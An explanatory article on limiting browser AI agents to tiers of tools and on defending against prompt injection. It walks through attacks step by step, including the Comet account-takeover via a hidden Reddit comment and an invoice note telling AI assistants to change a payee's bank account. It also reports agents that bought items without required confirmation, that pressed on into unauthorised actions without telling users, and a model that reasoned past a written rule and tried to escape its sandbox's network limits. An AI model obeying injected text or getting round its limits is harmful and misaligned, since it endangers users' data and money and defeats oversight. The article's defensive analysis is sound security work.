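# Limiting what an AI browser agent can do: read-only assistants, interactive agents and the risks of each

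## How browser agents work and how they cause harm

A browser agent is a language model connected to a web browser. The model takes in text or images and produces text, and surrounding software turns some of that text into browser operations such as clicks. A user can therefore ask the agent to book a flight or order groceries. In October 2024, Anthropic released tools that let its Claude models control a desktop and a browser. In 2025, Perplexity and OpenAI released browsers with built-in agents, Comet and ChatGPT Atlas, as Vardanyan recounts in *Building Browser Agents* (2025).

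These products differ mostly in their tools. A tool is an operation the software lets the model call, such as reading a page, opening an address, clicking or typing. Designs fall into tiers, from a read-only assistant that answers questions about one open page to a general interactive agent that acts on almost any site, often inside the user's own accounts. Strangers write most of the pages an agent reads, and the browser may give it access to the user's email, bank and shopping accounts. Much of the harm comes from this combination, and the rest comes from ordinary mistakes.

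### The agent loop

Google's current documentation for its Computer Use tool, which developers use to build such agents, breaks the process into four steps:

1. The developer's software sends the model the user's request and a screenshot of the current page.
2. The model replies with a proposed action, for example a click at certain coordinates.
3. The software executes the action in the browser, unless a safety check blocks it or the user refuses to confirm it.
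4. The software takes a new screenshot and returns it to the model. The cycle resumes at step 2 until the task ends.

The model can act on the browser only by writing a short structured message that names a tool and gives its arguments. Ordinary code then determines whether anything happens, so any limit that must hold even when the model misbehaves has to be enforced in code of this kind.

Playwright MCP is Microsoft's software for connecting models to a browser. In one small example, a user asks the agent to open a demonstration to-do list and add "Buy groceries", which takes two tool calls. The model first calls the navigation tool with the address, and the software returns a brief outline of the page, containing a heading and a text box with the reference "e5". The model then calls the typing tool with that reference, the text and an instruction to submit. The next outline shows the new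 item and a counter reading "1 item left".

That outline is an accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers. Vardanyan, who built and ran a commercial agent, compares it with two other ways of capturing a page. A screenshot preserves the layout a person would see, but models often misplace clicks on small, crowded targets such as the 24-pixel day cells of a calendar. The raw page structure is complete but very bulky. A single text box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" took more than 100 lines of code, compared with two entries in the accessibility tree. The tree's quality depends on how well the site labels its elements. It can also fail to show which element is on top, so the agent clicks a button behind an open dialog. Vardanyan's product combines the tree with occasional screenshots.

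Whether a model receives a page's underlying text or a screenshot also affects security. A model that receives the underlying text may read words that the user cannot see, such as white letters on a white background. Screenshots exclude some of this hidden text, but an attacker can still use visible text.

### Tools that observe and tools that act

Playwright's tools can mostly be sorted into those that observe and those that act. Taking a screenshot, capturing the accessibility tree and searching it for a phrase are observations. Clicking, typing, filling in a form, uploading a file and accepting a dialog are actions. Two kinds of tool are harder to classify. Opening an address fetches a page, but it also sends the address, which can contain data, to a server. Tools that run code in the page or the browser can do nearly everything the other tools can. Playwright includes these code tools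 in its core set, which is always on, so a developer who wants a read-only agent has to remove more than the click tool.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to models, lets a tool's supplier label it as read-only or destructive. A tool with no label counts as potentially destructive. These labels help sort tools, but Model Context Protocol (2026) calls them all hints, because a supplier can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. For a guarantee, the protocol's maintainers point developers to network controls or sandboxing, which means running the program in an isolated environment.

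Clicks are harder to restrict because the same tool call may open an email or delete it, depending on where the click lands, as Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *CELLMATE*. Forbidding the agent to click at certain coordinates would be useless, because the button at those coordinates changes with the site, the window size and the state of the page. *CELLMATE* instead determines what a click does from the messages that the browser sends to the website.

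### Requests, cookies and origins

Browsers and websites communicate through HTTP requests. A GET request asks the server for something, such as a page or an image, and by convention changes nothing there. A POST request submits data for the server to process, and many sites use it to receive an order, a message or a new password. On the code-hosting site GitLab, a POST request to a specific settings address adds a new access key to the user's account. Meng and colleagues use this example to show that the request means the same thing no matter how the agent reached the button.

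A task often becomes irreversible at its final request, such as the one that places an order or sends a form. *ClawBench* (2026), a test of agents on live websites, therefore has human annotators identify this request for each task, and the test software blocks it before it reaches the server. Its documentation adds that arbitrary browsing can still have side effects. Some sites also break the GET convention, so merely opening a link may unsubscribe a user from a mailing list. Even a GET request that follows the convention can leak private text in the address, since whoever runs the server can read it.

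A server recognises a returning user by a cookie, a small piece of data that the site stores in the browser and the browser sends back with later requests. After the user logs in, the server accepts the cookie in place of the password and treats requests that carry it as the user's own until the session ends. This includes requests made by an agent in the same browser. Playwright MCP keeps cookies and login state between sessions by default.

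Browsers have long had to keep sites apart while a user is logged in to several. They separate sites by origin, the combination of scheme (such as https), host (such as bank.com) and port (a number that identifies a service on the server). Under the same-origin policy, code from one origin cannot read or change another origin's content. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) gives the standard example of a user who has attacker.com open in one tab and bank.com in another. The policy stops the attacker's page from reading the bank's page or its cookies.

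The same-origin policy restricts the code in web pages, but an agent with access to two tabs can, like the user, read a balance in one and type it into the other. If an attacker's page can steer the agent, the policy no longer keeps the two sites separate. As Roesner and Kohlbrenner put it, the policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text in a page or file that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. The software developer Simon Willison and others coined the term independently in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes a stranger's input as a command. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that prompt injection works because the user's request and the web page end up in one sequence of text, and models cannot reliably rank instructions by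 where they came from. He distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is the victim, from jailbreaking, in which the user persuades a model to break its own rules.

An attacker can put instructions for an agent on a website they don't own. *Prismata* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks an agent to order the best-reviewed bow from a shop, and Eve, who has planted instructions in one of the reviews. The shop is honest and Alice chose it herself. A list of trusted sites would not protect her, because the trusted page contains Eve's text.

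In August 2025 the browser company Brave published a full demonstration against Comet. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe a user who opens a Reddit discussion and clicks Comet's button for summarising the page. One comment contains instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. Comet passed page text to its model without separating it from the user's request, and the agent then did the following:

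1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there.
2. It began a login with that email address at a variant of Perplexity's web address, which the browser treated as a different site, so that the existing login did not apply. Perplexity emailed the user a one-time password.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user had already logged in, and read the password.
4. It posted the email address and the password as a reply to the Reddit comment.

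Anyone reading the discussion could now take over the account. The user had clicked once, to request a summary, which requires no tool beyond reading the open page. The same-origin policy did not apply because no code from Reddit read anything in Gmail. The agent opened Gmail with the user's cookies, as the user might have, and copied the text back to Reddit. A block on unfamiliar sites would not have stopped the theft either, because the user had chosen to visit Reddit.

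Brave was building a rival agent and so had an interest in the result, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw within two days of Brave's report of 25 July. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete. A later one seemed to work on 13 August, but after publication Brave found that Comet still did not fully block this kind of attack. A single demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. Comet was not the only browser with this weakness. In early 2026 Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined seven browsers with built-in or add-on agents and carried out a complete cross-origin theft on ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode. They found the preconditions for such a theft in Comet, Chrome with Gemini and Claude for Chrome, but did not complete one in those browsers.

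Newer models are harder to fool with injected instructions. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison relays an August 2026 announcement by Anthropic that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against its coding agent in a test Anthropic commissioned. He asks for more independent confirmation. A coding agent also differs from a browser agent on the open web.

### Three conditions for data theft

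Willison's 2025 essay lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an outward channel, which is any way for data the agent has read to reach an outsider. Comet met all three. The account page and Gmail held the private data, the Reddit comment was the untrusted content, and the reply box was the outward channel.

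Theft needs all of these conditions, so removing any one blocks it. An agent in a fresh browser profile with no logins or personal files may obey an injected instruction, but it has nothing worth stealing. If no outsider's text reaches the model, no outsider can tell it to steal. If there is no outward channel, the model may read a password and try to send it, but the attempt will fail. These defences work even if the model doesn't recognise an attack. Willison distrusts products that promise to detect 95% of injections because an attacker can keep rephrasing until one gets through.

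Some of these conditions are harder to remove from a browser agent than others. Most of the web is untrusted content, and access to private data is often the reason for using the agent. Willison considers the agent's ability to send data out the easiest to remove, and cites Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that OpenAI began rolling out to personal accounts in June 2026. It limits the outbound network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that injected text may still reach the model and distort its answer.

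Some of the ways an agent can leak data are easy to overlook. Besides sending messages and submitting forms, it can load an image from an attacker's server, or show the user a link that contains the data and wait for a click. The conditions also apply to the agent's combined capabilities in a session. As Model Context Protocol notes, whether an email search tool is safe depends on the other tools available alongside it. Adding a single tool can be enough to meet all the conditions.

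The three conditions apply only to data theft. An injected instruction to delete a mailbox or buy something requires a page that the attacker can write on and the agent reads, and an agent with tools that can take those actions. The attacker doesn't need a way to send data out.

### Unintended state changes

A state change is a lasting change on a website or in an account, such as an order, a sent message or a deleted record. Agents also make such changes by mistake, without an attacker's involvement. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) lists examples of these mistakes on web pages, including submitting a form against the user's wishes, making an unwanted purchase and changing an account setting.

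OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives early figures on errors made by Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes, but the other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order. OpenAI then trained the model to ask before finalising such actions, and estimated that this cut the risk by about 90%.

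Unwanted purchases showed that some risk remained. In February 2025, the NZ Herald reported that Operator, on an errand involving cheap eggs, bought some without the confirmation that OpenAI's rules required and added more than US$18 in tip and fees. In November 2026, *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reported that an investor had received 72 eggs that were not on the shopping list. The story rests on a screenshot the investor posted. According to the agent's message, it had only filled the cart and the investor had checked out, which would mean that a person approved the order without noticing the error.

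Some of these failures begin when an agent meets an obstacle and tries to get round it. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 2,000 runs with simulated everyday errors, such as missing files and web pages that would not load. In 1,297 of the runs (64.9%), the agent did something unsafe of at least medium severity, and in about half of those it did not tell the user. When a web address returned "not found", the graders flagged unauthorised contact with third parties in 65 of 120 runs of one agent system. The overall figure does not carry over to browser agents, because several of the systems tested were coding agents with full access to files and commands, more than half of the error types were local to the computer, and every run contained an error by design. But the tendency to press on does not depend on file access, and higher reasoning-effort settings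 did not make the behaviour rarer.

Defences against prompt injection may do little to prevent an agent's own mistakes. Closing every outward channel for stolen data would not by itself have stopped either egg order, and there was no malicious text for a filter to catch. Jha and colleagues note that the designers of existing agent safeguards assumed an adversary, so it is unclear how well those safeguards work when the agent itself makes a mistake.

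## The four tiers and how to place a task in one

Removing a tool protects against both injections and the agent's own mistakes. An agent without a click tool, for example, cannot order eggs in either case. It therefore makes sense to sort agents by the tools they have. The table lists the tiers from the fewest tools to the most.

| Tier | Tools present | Tools absent | Typical tasks | Worst result of an injection | Worst result of a mistake |
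|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | Receives the open page and answers in text | Opening addresses, clicking, typing, running code | Summarising an article, extracting figures, explaining a settings page | A false answer that the user acts on, or a link in the answer that leaks page content | A wrong answer that the user acts on |
| Navigation-only agent | Reading and opening addresses | Clicking, typing, running code | Comparing prices, looking up public records | Private data leaves inside an address that the agent opens | The agent opens a link that changes something, or puts private text in a search address |
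| Limited-interaction agent | Reading, plus clicking and typing on named sites, elements or actions | The same tools anywhere else | Filling in one form, updating one set of records | A permitted action with the attacker's values, such as a payment to the wrong account | A permitted action with wrong values |
| General interactive agent | Reading, opening, clicking and typing on almost any site | Few or none | Booking a trip, clearing an inbox | Almost anything the user could do in a logged-in account, including losing control of it | An irreversible purchase, message or deletion in any of those accounts |

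These are the outer limits of what each tier allows, and most runs will come nowhere near them.

A task's tier depends on what the agent is able to do, not on how the task is worded. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), browser agents had tasks that asked them only to read, but they also had tools for clicking. Text injected into the page could lead them to a second site, where they approved a request for access to the user's account. A user who asks a general interactive agent for a summary runs all the risks in the table's last row, as Brave's demonstration against Comet showed.

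### Vardanyan's three patterns

Vardanyan describes three kinds of narrow agent already in commercial use. An assistant agent summarises pages, extracts data or guides the user. It cannot click, type or open new tabs, so it could talk someone through the settings of Amazon's cloud platform with no risk of changing them. Vardanyan rates assistant agents as highly useful with minimal risk, and thinks they account for most safe commercial use.

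A research agent can open pages, click and type, although its developers often let it type only in search bars. An allowlist limits it to certain sites, such as LinkedIn and public news sites, and code stops it from clicking elements labelled with words like "send" or "delete". A data-entry agent fills in particular forms within one tab or workflow and often cannot leave the site it works on.

The assistant agent matches the read-only assistant in the table, and the research and data-entry agents both count as limited-interaction agents. Vardanyan's patterns go straight from no browser tools to navigation, clicking and typing together, with no pattern for an agent that can open pages but cannot click or type.

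Navigation-only access should be a separate tier because opening pages and clicking on them create different risks. Opening an address gives the agent a way to send information out. Clicking and typing let it place orders, send messages and change settings, which opening an address rarely does. Someone who wants an agent to look up a price has to accept the risk of opening pages, but not the risk of clicking and typing.

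Google's Chrome team already controls the two abilities separately. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that a fixed check in code restricts model-written addresses to known, public ones. A separate list determines where the agent may click and type.

Opening pages is also more dangerous than it looks when the agent works inside the user's own browser. Trail of Bits, a security company, warns in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) that attackers can use a poorly isolated agent to compromise any data or service the browser can reach.

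An agent in the narrower, navigation-only tier will fail on sites that show their results only after a click on a filter or a "load more" button. That is presumably why Vardanyan gives research agents click and type tools.

### The case for specialised agents

Vardanyan goes further than describing narrow agents and argues that developers should stop building general ones. The argument has four steps:

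1. Models cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from instructions in a web page.
2. When an agent has access to a bank account or email, even a small failure rate is unacceptable.
3. Code, and not the model's judgement, should therefore set the limits.
4. Developers should therefore build specialised agents, each with only the access its job requires.

**Can models tell instructions from data?** In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C considers the comparison between the two attacks misleading. Developers can prevent SQL injection by passing a database its command and a stranger's data separately, but language models offer no such separation. Training a model to favour the user's instructions, or marking the page text as data, only makes an attack less likely to succeed. David C thinks the problem may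 never have a complete fix.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) likewise calls prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved. OpenAI trained a model to attack its own browser agent. In one attack the model found, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email planted in the inbox got the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

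Attack success rates have fallen a lot since Vardanyan wrote, at least for the best models. Anthropic first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser against an attacker that adapted its attempts and had 100 tries per environment. About 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, and 1.4% with Anthropic's improved safeguards. In a second test, reported in July 2026, the rate was 3.70% for Claude Opus 5 without safeguards, compared with 31.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 0.93% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. The tests must differ in difficulty, because Opus 4.8 did far worse in the second than the older Opus 4.5 did in the first.

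The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. That result presumably includes the safeguards, since the attack success rate without them was 3.70%. This is impressive, but zero failures in 129 independent trials would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers also choose their targets and methods, so their attempts will not resemble a random sample of test scenarios.

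Vardanyan's premise is still true if "reliably" means "with a guarantee", but it no longer works as a prediction that every good browser agent will often follow strangers' instructions. Many products, though, run on older or cheaper models.

**Is a small failure rate unacceptable?** Vardanyan's 1% figure is an illustration, not a measurement, and how much it matters depends on how many attacks an agent encounters. If each attack has an independent 1% chance of success, an agent that encounters 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one succeeding. At one attack a year, the risk is 1% a year. The companies that make these agents have more reason to worry than any single user, because an attacker can plant the same text where 10,000 agents will read it and expect about 100 successes.

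The size of the loss matters too. Few people would give up a summarising tool over a 1% chance of a bad summary, but many would refuse a 1% chance of an emptied bank account. Vardanyan compares prompt injection to phishing, which still catches highly intelligent people. Companies know this and give their employees email anyway, but they tend to limit the damage one deceived employee can cause, for example by requiring a second approval for large payments. Similarly, a small failure rate is a good reason to limit an agent's access to a bank account, but it doesn't show that every form of access is unacceptable.

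Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Opus 5 found one case where the model got past a written rule and another where an earlier version failed to get past a limit enforced in code. Neither case involved an attacker. In the first, written instructions told the model not to fetch web pages through the command line, but it reasoned its way to an interpretation that allowed an exception and fetched the page. In the second, the earlier version tried to get around its sandbox's network limits to search the web, and failed because the sandbox lacked the weakness it was trying to exploit. Anthropic saw attempts of this general kind in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses.

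*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) reports a larger test. Agents carried out banking and workplace-chat tasks in AgentDojo, a simulated environment that places an attacker's instructions in the data the agents read. They ran on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that blocks any tool call the agent has no permission to make. When agents had permission to use every tool, 48% of attacks succeeded. When Alhindi granted each agent only the tools its task required, 7% succeeded. The model was given the same list of tools in both conditions, and the kernel blocked all 2,095 forbidden calls that the model tried to make.

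The restriction may have made the agents less useful. Without an attack, they completed 58% of tasks with the narrow set of tools and 68% with the full set, but the difference was not statistically significant in a test of 37 tasks. The security gain is probably a best case, because Alhindi took each set of tools from the benchmark's own solution to the task. Someone who had to choose the tools before knowing the exact task would probably allow more of them. All the agents used GPT-4o mini, a small, older model.

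Every attack that still succeeded used only tools the task needed. About half sent money to the attacker with the payment tool the agent had for paying a bill. An agent can therefore misuse a tool it is allowed to use. Code can check details such as the payee or the amount as well as the tool's name, but only if someone can write the rule in advance.

Where no fixed rule is available, Chrome uses a second model to check whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. This model receives a description of the action without the page's unfiltered text, so an attacker cannot give it instructions directly. Vardanyan's third step is sound for any limit that a developer can state exactly, but an open-ended task will also need some judgement from a model or a person.

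Vardanyan recommends specialised agents, and so does *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025). It proposes ways of deliberately restricting agents so that they cannot solve arbitrary tasks, and applies them to ten kinds of application. Willison quotes its main reason, which is that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees as long as both agents and their defences depend on the current kind of language model.

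But dividing an agent into specialists can also make it less safe. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave 100 harmful browser tasks to a single GPT-4o agent, which refused 75 at the planning stage and completed 10. When they split the browser tools among two to four specialists under a coordinating agent, the teams refused only 40 to 45 at that stage and completed 27 to 38. A specialist that only clicks, for example, receives one small instruction at a time and may never see the harmful purpose.

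This experiment concerned malicious users, not injected text. The specialists together still had all the browser tools, whereas Vardanyan wants to remove access. His example is a LinkedIn research agent that cannot reach email or internal files. The result is a reason not to count on protection from splitting the same abilities among more agents.

Vardanyan founded FillApp, which makes a browser agent, and has a commercial interest in how people build such agents. The paper gives no attack rates for the three patterns, so its description of assistant agents as minimally risky rests on reasoning and experience. Its main measurement is a success rate of about 85% on WebGames, a set of 53 browser challenges. The agent in that test had a broad set of tools meant to match what a person can do in a browser. The score measures that agent's capability and is not evidence that a narrower agent would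 be safer.

### Which sites, and whose login

Two agents with identical tools can carry very different risks, depending on which sites they see and whether they use the user's logins. Both are chosen separately from the tier.

In Chrome's design, a component that never sees web content decides which origins are relevant to each task and sorts them into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. If a page contains an advertisement from an origin on neither list, the model does not receive the advertisement. Data from the permitted sites can flow only to sites where the agent may act. Google's first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act, because the company wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks. Parker presents the full design as the goal.

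A list of sites cannot separate the safe and sensitive parts of a single site. For a recruiting agent on LinkedIn, Vardanyan suggests using code to remove the messaging panel from the page outline before the model receives it, so that the model cannot leak conversations it has never read. *Prismata* replaces fixed tiers with permissions that depend on the task and the page. It labels each part of a page, hides some parts from the agent and restricts what the agent can do with others. Labels can be wrong, but they can only lower the content's privileges, which limits the damage. These permissions are more flexible than fixed tiers, but harder for a user to inspect beforehand.

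OpenAI recommends running Atlas's agent in logged-out mode whenever the task does not require an account, and otherwise logging in only to the sites the task needs. Willison quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that logged-in mode is most suitable for well-defined actions on very trusted sites. Even those sites can contain injected text, such as the planted bow review.

Whether an agent has access to the user's logged-in accounts can matter more than its tier. A general interactive agent in an empty browser profile could send a stranger an unwanted message through a contact form, but it could not read the user's email. A navigation-only agent with the user's logins poses a greater risk of data theft, because it could read a one-time password in the inbox and leak it by opening a web address that contains it.

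### Questions for placing a task

Many tasks mix reading with acting, so the user or developer should first break the task into steps. The first four questions give each step the lowest tier that can do it:

1. Does the open page contain everything the step needs? If so, a read-only assistant is enough.
2. Can the agent finish the step just by opening more pages? If so, use a navigation-only agent, preferably with a restriction on which addresses it can open.
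3. If the agent has to click or type, can someone list the necessary sites, fields and buttons beforehand? If so, use a limited-interaction agent and have code enforce the list.
4. If nobody can write that list, the step needs a general interactive agent. Could a person do this step instead?

The remaining questions can narrow the agent further, or send a step back to a person:

5. Which sites must the agent read, and on which of them does it need a login? Withhold the rest.
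6. Who could have written the text the agent will read, and would the user let that person operate these tools?
7. Could the step end in a payment, a message, a deletion or anything else that is hard to undo? If so, a person should approve or perform the final action.
8. Will text from this step reach an agent that handles another step? If so, ask question 6 again about that agent.

A vague request makes question 3 impossible to answer. OpenAI warns users against telling an agent to review their emails and "take whatever action is needed", because that much freedom makes it easier for hidden text to influence the agent. A request to find the latest message from one supplier and draft a reply is much easier to place in a tier.

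Question 6 adapts a rule, which David C endorses, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. An agent that can send email fails this test when it summarises a stranger's email. Applied strictly, the rule would leave a browser agent with almost no privileges on the open web, since anyone can write there. Users will often accept less protection than that, but answering the question shows where they are doing so.

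Chrome applies something like question 7. Its agent asks for confirmation before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a password saved in Google's password manager. Parker writes that it also tries to pause before a purchase, a payment or a message, so the user can approve or complete the action. Some of these checks depend on models that can miss a case.

### An invoice, step by step

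Suppose an accounts clerk at a small firm has an invoice open in a browser tab. A stationery supplier is charging £480 for 40 boxes of paper. The clerk wants an agent to summarise the invoice, check the charge against the supplier's public price page, fill in the firm's expense form and pay.

Summarizing the invoice is a task for a read-only assistant, because everything the assistant needs is on the open page. Anyone can send the firm an invoice, so the page may contain injected text. The worst likely result is a summary with a false total or bank account number, which the clerk can catch by comparing the summary with the invoice.

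A navigation-only agent in a logged-out browser profile should do the price check. The clerk, or a list in the software, should supply the address of the price page, since a link in a forged invoice could lead to a forged price list. Apart from that address, the agent should receive only the product name, so that it has no bank details or other confidential text to leak in a web address, whatever instructions the page contains.

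Filling in the expense form is a task for a limited-interaction agent. The agent needs a login for the firm's expense system and permission to type in four fields: supplier, invoice number, amount and category. It needs to click only the button that saves a draft. An injection or a mistake could put a wrong amount in the draft, but the clerk can correct the amount before submitting the draft.

Payment requires a general interactive agent if the agent has to navigate the bank's website, add a new payee and deal with whatever screens appear. The clerk could move the step to the limited-interaction tier by restricting the agent to one payment form and a list of saved payees. The agent then could not pay an unknown account, provided it cannot edit the list, but it could still pay the wrong amount or pay the same invoice twice. Under question 7, the clerk should therefore approve the payment or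 make it personally, which takes about a minute per invoice.

If the clerk uses a separate agent for each step, an instruction hidden in the invoice can still travel from one agent to the next. Alhindi tested a team of five agents that processed a small firm's invoices. Only one could read suppliers' email, and the agent that made payments could not approve them. Each agent satisfied Meta's Rule of Two, a guideline that no agent should combine untrusted input, private data and the power to change things or send data out. But the agents passed text to one another, so the team as a whole broke the rule.

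In the attack, a genuine invoice arrived from a supplier's usual email address, with a note containing instructions for any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in seven of them that agent changed the account. The attacker received no money during the test because the team had approved each invoice with the old account before the change, but the next payment to that supplier would have gone to the new account.

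Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with a small program that contained no model. It extracted the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each email and passed on nothing else. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed.

The clerk can do the same. Code should pass the form-filling agent the supplier, invoice number and amount as separate fields, not as the assistant's written summary. The bank details should come from the firm's own records. This works only for information that fits into fixed fields. If the supplier has attached a letter disputing an earlier payment, the clerk may want a summary of the letter. That summary should go to the clerk's screen, not to any agent that can act on it.

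## Building a read-only assistant

A read-only assistant is enough for the clerk's invoice summary. Building one mostly means leaving out the tools for opening addresses, clicking and typing, but it also requires other limits. Without them, the assistant may read far more than the question requires, and the browser may leak some of that text when it displays the answer.

### Sending page text through a fixed prompt

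The developer writes a template once, and code fills in the page's title and text whenever the user asks a question. The model cannot retrieve anything else. Firefox's AI Mode, a chatbot in the browser's sidebar, worked this way in early 2026. When a user clicked "Summarize page", Firefox produced a message containing the page's title, its text and a standard request for a concise summary. The message appeared in the chat window, so Roesner and Kohlbrenner could see exactly what the model had received. With other browsers, they mostly had to infer this from the agent's answers.

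A template limits what the model can read but does not stop prompt injection, because the page's text still reaches the model. Even a tab's title can carry an injection. Mozilla's *Is Smart Window safe and private*, which describes a newer Firefox assistant, lists a cap on tab title length among its protections.

The template should include only text that a person can see on the page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner hid a sentence in a test page, and ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome both read it. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome also read a password that the screen showed as dots. A summary rarely needs anything the user has typed, so the code should leave out the contents of form fields.

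Trail of Bits recommends letting users preview the exact text that goes to the model, which would expose hidden instructions. The company concedes that few people will read a long preview and many will accept it blindly. A preview is more useful for a short document, such as a one-page invoice.

### Registering no tools that act

A call to a tool that the software lacks does nothing, whether an injection or the model's own mistake caused it. Starting with an empty list of tools is safer than removing the dangerous ones from a standard set such as Playwright's, because it is easy to miss one.

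Some tools that seem read-only should also stay off the list. A web search sends its query to an outside company, and a tool that fetches pages can leak data in the addresses it opens. A tool that saves notes for later chats makes a lasting change too, though not on a website. Without these tools, users have to look up anything missing from the page and take every action themselves.

### Choosing which tabs and frames to include

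Many web pages contain frames, which display a second page inside the first, often from another origin, such as an advertisement or a video. The same-origin policy stops code in an advertisement from reading an email displayed around it. But if an assistant receives both, text in the advertisement may influence what the model reports about the email.

The safest default is to send the outer page of the current tab and no frames. This can leave out something the user wanted, such as a document in an embedded viewer, and the assistant may be unable to detect the omission. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Microsoft's Copilot about the frames on a test page, it answered that nothing in the page content suggested there were any. The software should therefore tell the user when it has left out a frame. A developer could also include frames from the page's own origin, which the same-origin policy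 already lets the page read.

The assistant should read other tabs only when the user selects them. Comparing two shops' product pages carries little risk. Adding a payroll page to a chat about a stranger's website is more dangerous, because the stranger's text could affect the assistant's answers about the payroll.

### Removing private regions

All seven browsers in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study gave their agents the page as the logged-in user saw it. Even a question about a news article could therefore expose an account name or a preview of a private message elsewhere on the page.

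Vardanyan's filter for LinkedIn messages deletes any container in the page outline that matches a term such as "Messaging" or "inbox". If LinkedIn renames its message panel, the private text may get through without anyone noticing.

A rule that keeps only the article body or a chosen table fails more safely, because if the site changes, the summary will probably be empty or obviously incomplete. On an unfamiliar site, the user can select the relevant passage by hand. Whichever rule the developer chooses, the software must not also send a screenshot of the whole page, since that would include the private regions.

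Vardanyan's product also uses a small model to cut long pages down to the relevant parts, which reduced costs by about 57% in one test of a long task. This trimming is no substitute for a privacy filter, because the small model reads the same untrusted text and an injection could influence what it keeps. Vardanyan makes the same objection to using a model to detect attacks.

Removing private text is worthwhile even without an attack, because most assistants send the page to a model on another company's servers. Mozilla passes Smart Window requests through its own server, which hides the user's IP address from the model provider, but the provider still receives the page text.

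### Displaying the answer without leaks

Models often format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, which the chat panel turns into web content. If an answer contains an image, the browser may fetch it from the address the model wrote. An injection could lead the model to put private text from the page into that address. The owner of the image server could then read the text, even though the assistant had no tools and the user clicked nothing.

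The chat panel should show text, lists and tables but never load remote images. It should also display any web code in the answer as plain text. As a backup, the developer can set a content security policy, a browser rule that stops a page from loading material from servers outside an approved list.

Links can also leak data before anyone clicks them. Some software fetches a preview of a link, which sends the address to the server. Even looking up a site's name can leak data. Trail of Bits demonstrated this by putting data in nonexistent names under a permitted domain, which were then looked up without encryption. The panel should turn off link previews and advance name lookups.

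A link that loads only when clicked can still leak data. Showing the full address helps a little, but stolen text can look like an ordinary tracking code. The safest choice is to display addresses as unclickable plain text. A less strict panel could allow only links copied exactly from the page, so that the model cannot compose a new one. An attacker could still learn something from which link the model chose to show. A choice among eight links, for example, could convey three bits, enough to answer three yes-or-no questions about the user.

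### What agents in seven browsers could read and do

Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran their tests in late January and early February 2026, using the latest stable version of each browser on a Mac. They tested Atlas with and without Agent Mode. They examined which parts of a page and which other tabs each agent read, whether it read or entered text in forms, whether it ran its own code, and whether information from one chat carried over to another tab.

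The test pages contained short statements about which animals someone called Alice liked: cats on the outer page, horses in a frame inside it, and koalas in another tab. If an agent included horses when asked which animals Alice liked, it had read the frame. Roesner and Kohlbrenner counted an ability as present if they saw it even once. When an agent failed, they repeated the test at least three times in fresh chats.

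| Agent | Read frames from other sites | Read tabs from other sites | Read text the user had typed | Typed into a page when asked | Used past chats in other tabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | Yes, except passwords | After a switch to Agent Mode | Yes |
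| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, including passwords | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, except passwords | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes, including passwords | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | Yes, except passwords | Yes |

Claude for Chrome was the only agent that ran its own code in pages. It is a browser extension with access to every site, while each of the other agents is made by the browser's maker. This is why Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution users against it.

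They also asked each agent to follow the instructions on a test page. Atlas in Agent Mode complied, while Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini refused. The test was deliberately simple, so the refusals are weak evidence of how those agents would handle a skilled attacker.

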